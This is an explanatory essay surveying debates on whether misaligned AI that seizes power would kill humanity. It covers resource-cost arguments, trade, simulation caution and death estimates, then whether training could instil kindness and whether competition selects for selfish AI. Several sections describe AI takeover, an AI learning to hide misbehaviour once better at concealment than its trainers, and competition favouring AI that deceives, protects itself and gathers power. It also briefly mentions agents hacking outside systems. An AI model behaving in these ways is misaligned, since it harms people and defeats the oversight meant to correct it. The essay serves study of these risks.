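Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if an AI doesn't care about us and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." This could happen without any evolved drive, but only if the AI were unwilling to sacrifice even a little to keep people alive, so it matters how much it would have to sacrifice.

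### The Earth's share of the Sun

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches the Earth's distance, *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

*R* is about 6.4 million metres and *d* is about 150 billion metres, so the share is about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

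Some supporters of faster AI development argue that a superintelligence will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) with an analogy about the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but he won't send it to you just because he would hardly miss it.

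This is a good answer to the claim that an indifferent AI would spare us. But the same figure shows how little an AI would have to care to spare us. Suppose an AI values the Sun's whole output at 1, and each part of it in proportion. It will leave a gap in its solar collectors if it values a living Earth at more than 0.00000000045, but not if it values a living Earth at zero.

Keeping people alive would take even less energy than keeping the Earth as it is. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He concludes that if developers could make an AI care about people, we wouldn't need the solar system to be large.

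Some AIs would not want all the sunlight, and one might be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky answers that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He is probably right, but companies want an AI that works hard on the tasks they set, and such an AI need not want all the sunlight for itself.

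If an AI could reach other stars, sparing people would probably hinder it mainly by delaying it. It would have to build its industry more carefully, and because the universe is expanding, starting later would put some distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that the delay would probably be less than a month. He thinks the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. Christiano's estimate of what an AI could gain by killing people is similar, between a billionth and a trillionth.

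### Would slight concern be enough?

Christiano argues that it would be surprising if an AI didn't care even this much. His comments come from an exchange with Soares, collected in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024). He says people kill cows because they get something substantial from it, but wouldn't do so for an arbitrarily small benefit. He thinks humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on what weaker creatures want.

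An AI might need only a trillionth of its resources to spare humanity. The same share of humanity's resources would be about $100 a year in total, and Christiano notes that we would pay far more for much odder causes, such as treating fictional characters well. He thinks it is overconfident to be 90% sure that an AI would give up less than a trillionth when the one intelligent species we can observe is at least a million times more generous. One species is a small sample, and whether an AI would come to care about people at all depends on how developers train it. But even a small chance of kindness would cast doubt on the claim that extinction is nearly certain.

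Soares replies that the wrong kind of concern wouldn't help. He calls Christiano's version "pseudokindness" because he thinks the word "kindness" has too many other associations. He argues that an AI could spend a trillionth of its resources satisfying people's preferences and still ruin their lives. If it granted everyone's wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would end up alive and well.

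Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples, as illustrations rather than predictions, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement. An AI might grant the first wish someone makes for humanity's destruction, or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. Its other preferences might also distort its concern for us. People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that cause agonising deaths, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit humans to suit its taste.

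In some of these cases everyone would die, but in others people live on in a world they wouldn't have chosen. The cases therefore support the claim that an AI's slight concern for us is unlikely to give us a good future more strongly than the claim that it would fail to keep us alive. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as death. Soares says he would count an AI replacing us with an improved imitation of humanity as killing us.

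Another objection is that an AI might care about people but always find something better to do with the resources. A participant in the online discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. If they cost the same, the shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Even if sparing humanity took only a billionth of the resources an AI could reach, that might be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An AI that valued humanity as much as a thousand stars would let us die to get the galaxy.

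Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that would give up a small share of its resources no matter how rich it was. He added that even people who care mainly about the total amount of good in the universe probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy. An AI could have either kind of concern, and nobody knows which is more likely.

If very small motives can decide what happens to the Earth, small motives to use it for something else matter too. An AI might slightly prefer to turn Earth in particular into a data centre, or to keep a version of its ecosystem without people. Sparing us would take few resources, but we can't infer from this that a preference for sparing us would be stronger than these others.

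### Trade and caution

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if it got something in return. Economists have long known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, a result called comparative advantage. Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries, each of which wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
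|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

In the last column, Freedonia trades 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. The trade saves Freedonia an hour, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster than Sylvania does.

But if Freedonia could save two hours by seizing Sylvania's land, it would do better to take the land than to trade. Comparative advantage shows only that trade beats leaving each other alone. Yudkowsky observes that comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory once there were cars, because a horse's work wasn't always worth its hay. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page of the supplement, he and Soares argue more generally that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. An AI that could build a better worker from the same materials would have no economic reason to keep us.

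People would have more to offer an AI that was still fairly weak. It might need them to run power stations and mines, and Greenblatt suggests that it could benefit from human allies while it was taking over. He also points out that coups often involve surprisingly little killing. Another participant in the discussion of his notes replied that coup leaders usually want people to rule over, which an AI might not. That is a real difference, but an AI, like a coup leader, would also have reason to avoid mass killing because it provokes resistance.

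Greenblatt also gives weight to trade with others who might care about us. For example, an AI might meet aliens who would give it something in return for keeping humans alive. He includes acausal trade, in which two parties that never communicate each keep their side of a bargain because they predict that the other will. Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, although most people he meets would consider that death.

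An AI might also spare people out of caution. Christiano suggests that a civilisation that wanted to survive could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has won, and reward the AI if it treats people kindly. An AI that had really won would then have to consider that it might be in such a simulation. If it thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that killing people would make it lose everything, it should be willing to give up as much as a millionth of its resources to spare them, which is probably far more than it would need to.

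This idea is ingenious, but we would be unwise to rely on it, because it depends on what the AI believes about who might be watching. Some watchers might want something other than our survival, such as a frozen copy of humanity to study, and the AI would have to weigh their offers too.

### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, on average about half of the people then alive would die, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He defines a takeover as AIs gaining effectively all power by means other than deals with humans that the AIs largely honour. He defines extinction as everyone being dead within 300 years as a result of the takeover. He also counts it as death if an AI changes people without their consent in ways they would consider as bad as dying.

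He divides the risk by cause:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die, including the cases of extinction |
| Killing to win or keep power | 5%, if industry hasn't caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
| Wanting to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

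Together these make extinction about 25% likely. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so on average about 51% of people die (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35).

The figure for industry is based on an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. It might not be enough if the AIs were very impatient or never got around to protecting people.

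It might also fail if AIs were racing each other. If two equal AIs had industries that doubled in size every month, and one paused for a month to protect the Earth, it would end up with a third of their combined industry instead of half. It would then give up a sixth of the total to spare people, rather than a billionth. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

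Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He has since become slightly more pessimistic, and in the discussion he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something as bad to them, to about 35%. He also put the chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake at about 35%. Much of his remaining hope depends on AIs sparing people as part of a trade with aliens or unseen civilisations, so someone who doubts that AIs would make such trades should expect considerably more deaths than he does. One reader found his reasoning sensible but put the chance of AIs having even a slight reason to spare us, including trade, at no more than 10–15%.

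Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. In 2025, MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, said that its research leaders would put the chance of extinction at upward of 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. These figures aren't directly comparable, because MIRI's includes the chance that a takeover happens at all, while Christiano's and Greenblatt's assume that it already has. Someone who thought a takeover was 20% likely and accepted Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover would put the chance of extinction from this cause at 5%.

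Greenblatt doesn't think people should act very differently if the share who would die is 25% rather than 90%, because a takeover would leave humanity powerless either way. But the share does affect what researchers should tell the public. A participant in the discussion of Soares's post argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If survival is a real possibility, he said, it would be deceptive to tell them they will almost certainly die.

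## Whether an AI without evolved instincts would lack kindness too

Natural selection produced sympathy, shame and a sense of fairness as well as aggression. The symmetry objection to the evolutionary argument is that if an AI has no urge to dominate because it never evolved, it may have no sympathy for the same reason. This matters because estimates of how many people would survive an AI takeover depend heavily on whether the AI would care about them at all.

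These feelings matter most when someone could gain by doing harm and get away with it. A carer looking after a confused old man could easily empty his bank account. Most carers don't want to, and would be ashamed if they did. A carer who felt no spite, sympathy or shame would be harmless until she had a use for the money. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Ben Goertzel describing present-day AI in similar terms, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into outside systems: "These models are not evil. They're amoral."

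An AI without evolved instincts could still get kindness from other sources, such as the human writing it learns from or a deliberate choice by its designers. But it could get aggression from other sources too, so we can't use its lack of an evolutionary history to rule out bad motives while taking good ones for granted.

### How helping others can spread

The Hawk-Dove game shows how selection can spread aggression, and biologists have two standard accounts of how it can spread kindness. W. D. Hamilton explained help between relatives in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help its sister can become more common even if the helper has fewer offspring as a result, because the sister may carry the same gene. According to Hamilton's rule, such help spreads when

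*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the share of their genes that both inherited from recent common ancestors. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8.

Suppose an animal gives away food that would have let it raise one more offspring, and the recipient raises three more. If the recipient is a full sibling, *rb* is 1.5, which is more than the one offspring given up, so the habit spreads. If the recipient is a cousin, *rb* is only 0.375, so the habit doesn't spread. An AI has no genes, so its relatedness to any person is zero, and *rb* is zero however much the person gains.

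The other account is reciprocity, which Robert Trivers used to explain why unrelated animals help each other. Suppose two animals meet repeatedly, and each can help the other gain 3 units by giving up 1. If both help, each gains 2 per meeting. An animal that takes help without returning it gains 3, but only once if its partner then stops helping.

Let *w* be the chance, after each meeting, that two animals will meet again. The average number of meetings is 1/(1 − *w*), so an animal that keeps helping can expect a total of 2/(1 − *w*). This is at least 3, the reward for cheating, when *w* is at least 1/3. If *w* is 1/2, helping gives 4 and is the better choice. If *w* is 1/5, helping gives only 2.5, so cheating is better.

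More generally, the chance of meeting again must be at least as large as the cost of helping divided by the benefit the partner can give back. If helping a person costs an AI 1, then:

| Benefit the person can give back | Chance of meeting again that the AI needs |
|---|---|
| 3 | at least 1/3 |
| 1.25 | at least 4/5 |
| 1 | certainty |
| 0.5 | no chance is high enough |

As an AI becomes more capable, it will probably have less use for people's help. Once helping people takes more resources than they can give back, an AI that helps only to get something in return will stop, even if it is certain to meet them again. Keeping people alive might take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, but reciprocity would still give it no reason to do so if people could offer nothing in exchange.

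A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* prefers the philosopher Brian Skyrms's explanation of why animals help each other. Genes spread locally, so animals with similar habits tend to live near each other. Helpers therefore mostly meet other helpers and gain 2 from each such meeting, while cheats mostly meet other cheats and gain nothing. The commenter doubts that this would apply to a powerful AI, which wouldn't have evolved alongside us and would have little reason to expect our behaviour to match its own.

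### Kindness beyond relatives and partners

These conditions explain how kindness evolved, but kind people also help those who don't meet them. They send money to strangers abroad, adopt unrelated children and nurse injured hedgehogs, which aren't close relatives and won't return the favour.

Yann LeCun has made the same observation about parental care. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he said that humans and many other species are inclined to protect and befriend helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. He regards this as a side effect of the instinct to care for offspring.

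An AI wouldn't necessarily be unkind to people just because it isn't related to them and doesn't need them. Natural selection gave humans kind feelings that roughly tracked relatedness and the chance of being helped in return, but people also feel kindness toward many others who are neither relatives nor likely to help them. An AI with similar feelings might extend them to us, but we would still need to explain how it would come to have them.

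Our ability to go beyond what selection favoured is not entirely reassuring, either. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* observes that people regularly sacrifice genetic success for other things they value, and suggests that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that ours include genetic success. People use contraception because they have other priorities, not because they are hostile to their genes. An AI trained to be kind might likewise put other goals ahead of kindness.

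### Soares on why training might not produce kindness

Some researchers hope that training will make an AI kind, much as growing up among other people helps make a child kind. Nate Soares describes this hope in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) and gives some evidence for it. Sociopaths haven't taken over the human population, because people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care about them. Perhaps the simplest way for an AI to treat others well, if developers reward it for doing so, is also to care about them.

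Soares doesn't expect this to work. He assumes that kindness helped our ancestors have children mainly by making alliances easier to form. But an AI could win its partners' trust without caring what happens to them, for example by building up a record of honesty or letting them inspect its reasoning.

Even a mind that adopted some of its partners' aims might do so in ways we wouldn't recognise as kind. Human kindness involves many details, such as how long we stay patient, which kinds of cheating we notice, and how much of another person's aims we take on. Power tends to corrupt people, and we have some idea of what to watch for, but an AI might be corrupted by different circumstances that nobody would know to guard against.

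Empathy may also depend on a quirk of the brain. Soares thinks it plausible that we understand other people with the same machinery we use to understand ourselves, so imagining someone else's pain can easily hurt us too. An AI might model people with separate machinery, and could then predict exactly how much something would hurt a person without being bothered by it. He offers this as one example of how the same training could affect different minds differently, and doesn't claim it proves that an AI would lack empathy.

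His last reason is that an AI might reason its way out of whatever kindness it had. Suppose it notices that it is kind to people in front of its camera but not to people it can't see. It could resolve the inconsistency by being kind to everyone or to nobody. People's values can change this way too. Someone who enjoys sneering at opponents may have a slight doubt about it, and on reflection may side with the doubt even though the enjoyment is stronger.

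Commenters on *Niceness is unnatural* agreed with much of this but thought it left out deliberate design. One pointed out that engineers needn't repeat the evolution of kindness to copy it. How it evolved matters only through its effects on the human brain, so they could study the brain instead. If empathy turned out to require shared machinery for modelling oneself and others, engineers would have to build that in. The commenter also expected AI developers to make some similar choices anyway, because shared machinery is an easy shortcut and machine learning tends to find easy shortcuts.

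The same commenter replied to the point about reflection that an AI that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would try to avoid any change that it could foresee would destroy its altruism. An AI has the same instrumental reason to protect a good goal as any other. This is reassuring if the AI is already firmly kind, but Soares worries about an AI whose kindness is still a loose collection of habits when it begins to examine itself. The commenter accepted that getting a value past that stage would probably be difficult.

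Another commenter proposed that an AI wouldn't need human values if it aimed to increase people's ability to achieve whatever they might want. That goal is simpler to specify than everything people care about. An opponent replied that the easiest way to empower someone might be to turn them into a far more intelligent being, whether or not their goals survived. The first commenter thought it would be easier for the AI to make itself more intelligent and act on the person's behalf. But that helps only if the AI uses its intelligence for what the person wants now, which is hard to specify for the reasons Soares gives.

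### "Don't steal" or "don't get caught"

In a conversation with Yudkowsky about how children become moral, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described a child whose parents punish him for stealing. The child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and most children learn at least some of the first lesson. Alexander asked why an AI wouldn't do the same, and whether evolution had prepared children to interpret punishment as a moral lesson.

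Yudkowsky argued that upbringing brings out sympathy in children because they are born ready to develop it. He compared them to animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold doesn't contain instructions for making fur, and it won't thicken the fur of a species without that response. Responding to the weather also takes more built-in machinery than having thick fur all year. He added that the Soviet Union had tried and failed to raise a new kind of human being. That wasn't a controlled experiment, but the comparison with fur does show that we can't expect the same training to work on every mind.

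Alexander suggested that ordinary learning might be enough. A five-year-old who tries stealing only when he thinks nobody will notice still gets caught, because he is bad at judging when that is. He therefore settles on never stealing and may not reconsider when he is older.

Whether this would work depends on how often the child gets caught. Suppose he gains 1 from an undetected theft and loses 3 when he is punished. If he gets caught in four of every ten thefts that he thinks are safe, he gains 6 and loses 12, so he does better by never stealing. If he gets caught only once in ten, he gains 9 and loses 3, so he learns to be careful instead. Never stealing is better if the chance of getting caught is above a quarter. An AI might therefore learn a sincere rule while it was still bad at hiding misbehavior, but an AI that was already better at hiding it than its trainers were at finding it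 would learn to hide it.

Yudkowsky also argued that evolution had to build our instincts with very little genetic information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible letters, which comes to 750 megabytes. He guesses that only a tenth of this does anything and that a tenth of that wires the brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes for a brain with 100 trillion connections. Any instinct had to fit into that space and use what the brain already had. Our ancestors could already predict other people by imagining themselves in their place, so a small addition could make them wince when they saw someone else drop a rock on his own foot.

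Current AI training adjusts an enormous number of parameters directly, so it has no such need to economise. Alexander asked whether engineers could copy the brain structure that makes children learn "don't steal", and Yudkowsky answered that they couldn't with anything like present methods. His estimate of the genome's size is very rough, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. The argument is a reason not to expect human empathy to appear by itself, but it is weaker evidence that engineers couldn't produce something with the same function.

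### Sympathy and spite from the same mechanism

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at Astera, is trying to work out what engineers would have to copy. He thinks people learn during their lives through something like reinforcement learning, with innate drives supplying the reward. Eating when hungry feels good, for example, so we learn how to get food. In his view, the social instincts are further rewards that evolution added to this system. The system could learn and plan without them, but he expects it would be ruthless.

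In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes four of these rewards, which he thinks come from closely related brain circuits:

| | Towards a friend | Towards an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about how the other person feels | Sympathy: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Schadenfreude: their suffering feels good |
| Thinking about how they feel about you | Approval: you want them to like and admire you | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

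If Byrnes is right, compassion and spite come from much the same mechanism, with the rewards reversed for enemies. An AI without the mechanism would have neither, as the symmetry objection implies. But designers needn't copy every reward in the table. Byrnes suggests building an AI that regards everyone as a friend, so that the rewards in the right-hand column never arise. He isn't sure this would work, because an AI that had never experienced a major human emotion might be worse at simulating what people feel. His account of the brain is also his own hypothesis, which he calls a sketch.

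### Hinton's mothers and LeCun's guardrails

Geoffrey Hinton brought the idea of built-in care to a wide audience in August 2025, when he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". He argued that companies wouldn't be able to keep a far more intelligent AI submissive, because it would find ways around their controls. The only example he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. But he said he didn't know how developers could give AI such instincts, according to Egan, in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*.

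Hamilton's rule makes Hinton's example of a mother and baby less encouraging. A mother shares half her genes with her baby, so maternal care is among the easiest kinds of kindness for selection to produce. An AI would need the same devotion without that evolutionary history. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questions whether humans have a maternal instinct at all. Hinton could drop the word "instinct" and still say that AI should care about people as much as a good mother does, but engineers would then have no particular mechanism to copy.

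Hinton has since repeated the proposal several times. In 2026 he told a conference in Toronto that it was "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. When he returned to Las Vegas that August, he said that people still had to work out how to make AI benevolent. In October he addressed the problem that a superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own code. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he answered that a mother may want to sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. He said developers should likewise design an AI that doesn't want to remove its concern for people.

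This is a good reason to think that real care could last. It doesn't help us produce that care, and it doesn't apply to an AI that only behaves as if it cared. Hinton also said in 2025 that "most" caring AIs would want to keep the instinct, so some might not. He expects the caring ones to protect us from the others.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and friend of Hinton's, told CNN the day after his 2025 speech that he had framed the problem the wrong way. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection makes sense even if Hinton's plan works perfectly. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Humanity in that position would be safe but disempowered. But babies grow up, and a good mother wants them to. Li offered a standard for how people should build and use AI, but she didn't explain how to make a superintelligence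 respect it.

Emmett Shear, briefly interim head of OpenAI, suggested at the same conference that people should form collaborative relationships with AI instead of trying to instil human values in it. This may work well while each side needs the other. But if the collaboration depends only on what each side gets out of it, it will fail when people no longer have enough to offer.

LeCun described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"...* quotes his plan to hardwire an AI so that it can act only to complete the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails, mainly submission to humans and empathy. He would add many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He said these would be the equivalent of instincts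 in animals and humans.

LeCun also wanted safeguards in 2019, so he hasn't changed his mind. But his safeguards, like Heylighen's guardrails, would be unnecessary if a lack of evolved instincts were enough to make AI safe.

A hardwired guardrail would be stronger than the penalty for disabling the switch in the warehouse example, because it would rule an action out instead of making it less attractive. But the AI would still have to recognise which actions to rule out. Detecting a person near a moving arm is fairly easy, but an empathy guardrail would have to detect that a plan will humiliate someone next year, which is much harder. The two main guardrails can also conflict, for example if someone orders the AI to hurt another person, so the designers would have to decide which takes priority.

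LeCun's plan also needs a kind of AI that is still a research project. In a conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that an AI with a model of the world could predict the results of its actions and search for a sequence of actions that leads to a chosen outcome. Guardrails could limit this search. He says that a language model alone doesn't plan this way, and that he is putting all his effort into systems that learn to make predictions in terms of abstract features of the world.

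### Byrnes's unsolved problems

Byrnes works through the practical difficulties in more detail than Hinton or LeCun did in these remarks. He assumes that someone has built an AI that learns like a human brain, which nobody has yet done, and asks what reward the programmers should give it. The AI would need concepts of human emotions that the programmers could locate, and it would have to use them when it thought about people. Those thoughts would then have to trigger the rewards for sympathy and approval. He suggests the AI could learn about emotions from large numbers of online videos, and about approval from conversations with people. But he says nobody has a complete model of human emotions, and he doesn't know how to get one soon.

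Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes the approval reward would prevent this, since in humans it leads to pride in being honest, helpful and respectful of other people's wishes. The reward for sympathy must also be strong enough to have an effect without overwhelming everything else. He thinks there must be workable settings, but nobody knows what they are.

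The AI would also have to care about the right beings. People have innate ways of recognising one another, such as by face and voice. These work well enough to include relatives and exclude bacteria, but people differ on cases in between, such as whether to care about the feelings of flies. An AI might ignore people as we ignore bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Byrnes considered at length whether kindness would survive a great difference in power. When he feels tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence might think of lies that nobody could detect, and this kind of shame wouldn't stop it from telling them. But he noticed that he dreads getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and that he happily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He concluded that his real motive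 is pride in being honest. He thinks this pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

An AI that only wanted approval would probably learn to seem honest rather than be honest, because seeming honest is easier to learn and earns the same praise. Byrnes therefore prefers to start with an AI that hates being confused and loves to understand things, hoping it will come to take pride in finding the truth and telling people. It would study the dangers of superintelligence and discuss the options with humans. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the others he can think of seem even worse. He next wants to study why people's personalities differ, since some people grow up much kinder and more honest than others, partly because of their genes.

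## Whether competition between AI systems breeds selfishness

Premise 3 of the evolutionary argument is that natural selection did not make AI. People have wondered whether machines would stay outside evolution since at least 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. That year, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us.

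*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the most detailed modern version of this argument. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between armies already exposes AI to natural selection, which will probably make the most influential systems selfish.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how many successors individuals leave. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated these three conditions without mentioning genes, or even living things. Hendrycks gives the example of Google's Chrome, a web browser whose design spread although it had no offspring. More people installed Chrome because they liked its features, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same underlying technology.

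Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three conditions. Companies, armies and private users adapt AI systems to different purposes, so the systems vary. Developers often build a new system by modifying an old one. Even when they train a system from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before, so it resembles its predecessors. People also buy, copy and imitate some systems more than others.

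A formula called the Price equation describes what happens next. If successors closely resemble their predecessors, the average value *Z* of a trait changes in one generation by

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W*

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, and *W* is the average of *w*. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much *w* and *z* rise and fall together. Suppose three AI agents score 1, 2 and 3 for persistence, or how hard they keep trying when something gets in their way. Customers order one copy each of the first two and four copies of the third. The covariance is 1 and the average number of copies is 2, so average persistence rises by a half, from 2 to 2.5. The increase is the same whether customers wanted persistence, wanted something that goes with it, or never noticed that the agents differed.

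### What competition would favour

Lewontin's conditions imply that the population of AI systems will change, but not that it will get worse. Hendrycks's claim that it will get worse depends on a prediction about which systems will win.

He expects people to hand over more and more decisions because their rivals do. A company whose AI has spent a year writing successful adverts from detailed instructions may find it cheaper to just ask for another campaign and give the AI a bank account. After months without a mistake, managers stop checking its work. Companies that keep checking have higher costs and react more slowly, so they lose business.

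Moral rules can also be a disadvantage. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so it will sometimes earn less. A company is more likely to still be running an AI in ten years if the AI is entangled with daily operations than if it is easy to switch off. An agent with more money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it. Hendrycks concludes that competition would favour agents that deceive people, protect themselves and gather power, even if nobody set out to build them. This could happen quickly, because the speed of selection depends on the number of generations, and an AI generation might last minutes.

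His evidence that competition erodes safety comes from the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers later turned to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but nobody fully understands. This shows that developers will give up a useful safety property for better performance, but not that they will end up with selfish systems, since a system can be hard to understand and still be harmless.

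Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly, to mean any behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often being selfish. By that standard, the power loom was selfish too, since it put weavers out of work. Selection almost certainly favours selfish AI in this sense, because that claim means little more than that successful products replace whatever came before. It is a much bigger claim that selection favours AI that would lie to its owners or fight them for control.

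He doesn't expect competition to produce a paperclip maximiser, however. An AI obsessed with paperclips would do badly against rivals that weren't.

### Blind and guided selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs meet them too, since they vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet most breeds are meek and friendly, because people kill dogs that attack them or keep those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

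They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each axis of this space represents one way in which a population can resemble a textbook case of natural selection. The axes include how accurately offspring copy their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck, and whether small changes in design usually make only a small difference to success. Many populations are textbook cases in some respects but not others. For example, most computer viruses multiply without mutating, and empires compete without having offspring.

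Boudry and Friederich think AI development is a long way from the textbook case:

| | Wild hares | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely engineers' deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Usually small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of inherited traits | Two parents | Any system developers can learn from, including a rival's |
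| What determines which ones multiply | Survival and mating | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

The last row matters most to their argument. People decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 didn't produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their breeding, and Boudry and Friederich think AI is domesticated in the same sense. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates.

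A domesticated animal or AI isn't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select the AI that was best at killing. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the results depend on what the breeders want.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix. He argues that the distinction between natural and artificial selection isn't useful here, because people under pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, not what they would ideally want. That may be true, but it doesn't establish which AI traits will keep them competitive. If customers punish deception, competition will work against deceptive AI.

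### The Siberian foxes

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known experiment on domestication, breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who worked with him in Siberia and later ran the project, described the method and results in 1999.

Starting when each cub was a month old, an experimenter regularly offered it food while trying to stroke and handle it. A final test at seven or eight months placed foxes that fled or bit in the lowest class, those that put up with handling in the middle class, and those that wagged their tails and whined at the experimenter in the highest. Typically no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females became parents. The researchers didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would come from breeding.

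By the sixth generation, some cubs were so eager for human company that the researchers added a new class, the "elite". Like puppies, these foxes whimpered for attention and licked people. They made up 18% of cubs in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70–80% of the population after forty years. The researchers bred another line for aggression, and those foxes became more hostile to people.

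The fox experiment strongly supports one of Boudry and Friederich's claims, that the fierceness of a competition doesn't determine what kind of individual wins it. At least nineteen out of twenty males failed to breed, which is harsher selection than in most markets, yet the winners were the friendliest foxes.

The foxes also changed in ways nobody had selected for. Some had floppy ears, curly tails or patches of white fur. Kathryn Lord and colleagues argued in 2019 that fur farmers had already bred foxes with some of these traits, so the experiment may not have caused all of them. But breeders often get traits they didn't select for, and they can remove the unwelcome ones only if they notice them.

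### Selecting what people can see

In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary for general readers, Boudry (2025) quotes Darwin's comparison of breeders with nature. "Man can act only on external and visible characters," Darwin wrote, whereas nature can act on every internal organ. Boudry uses the passage to introduce guided selection, but it also suggests a problem with relying on guided selection to make AI friendly. Breeders of AI can select only for the friendliness they observe, and an AI may seem friendly without being so.

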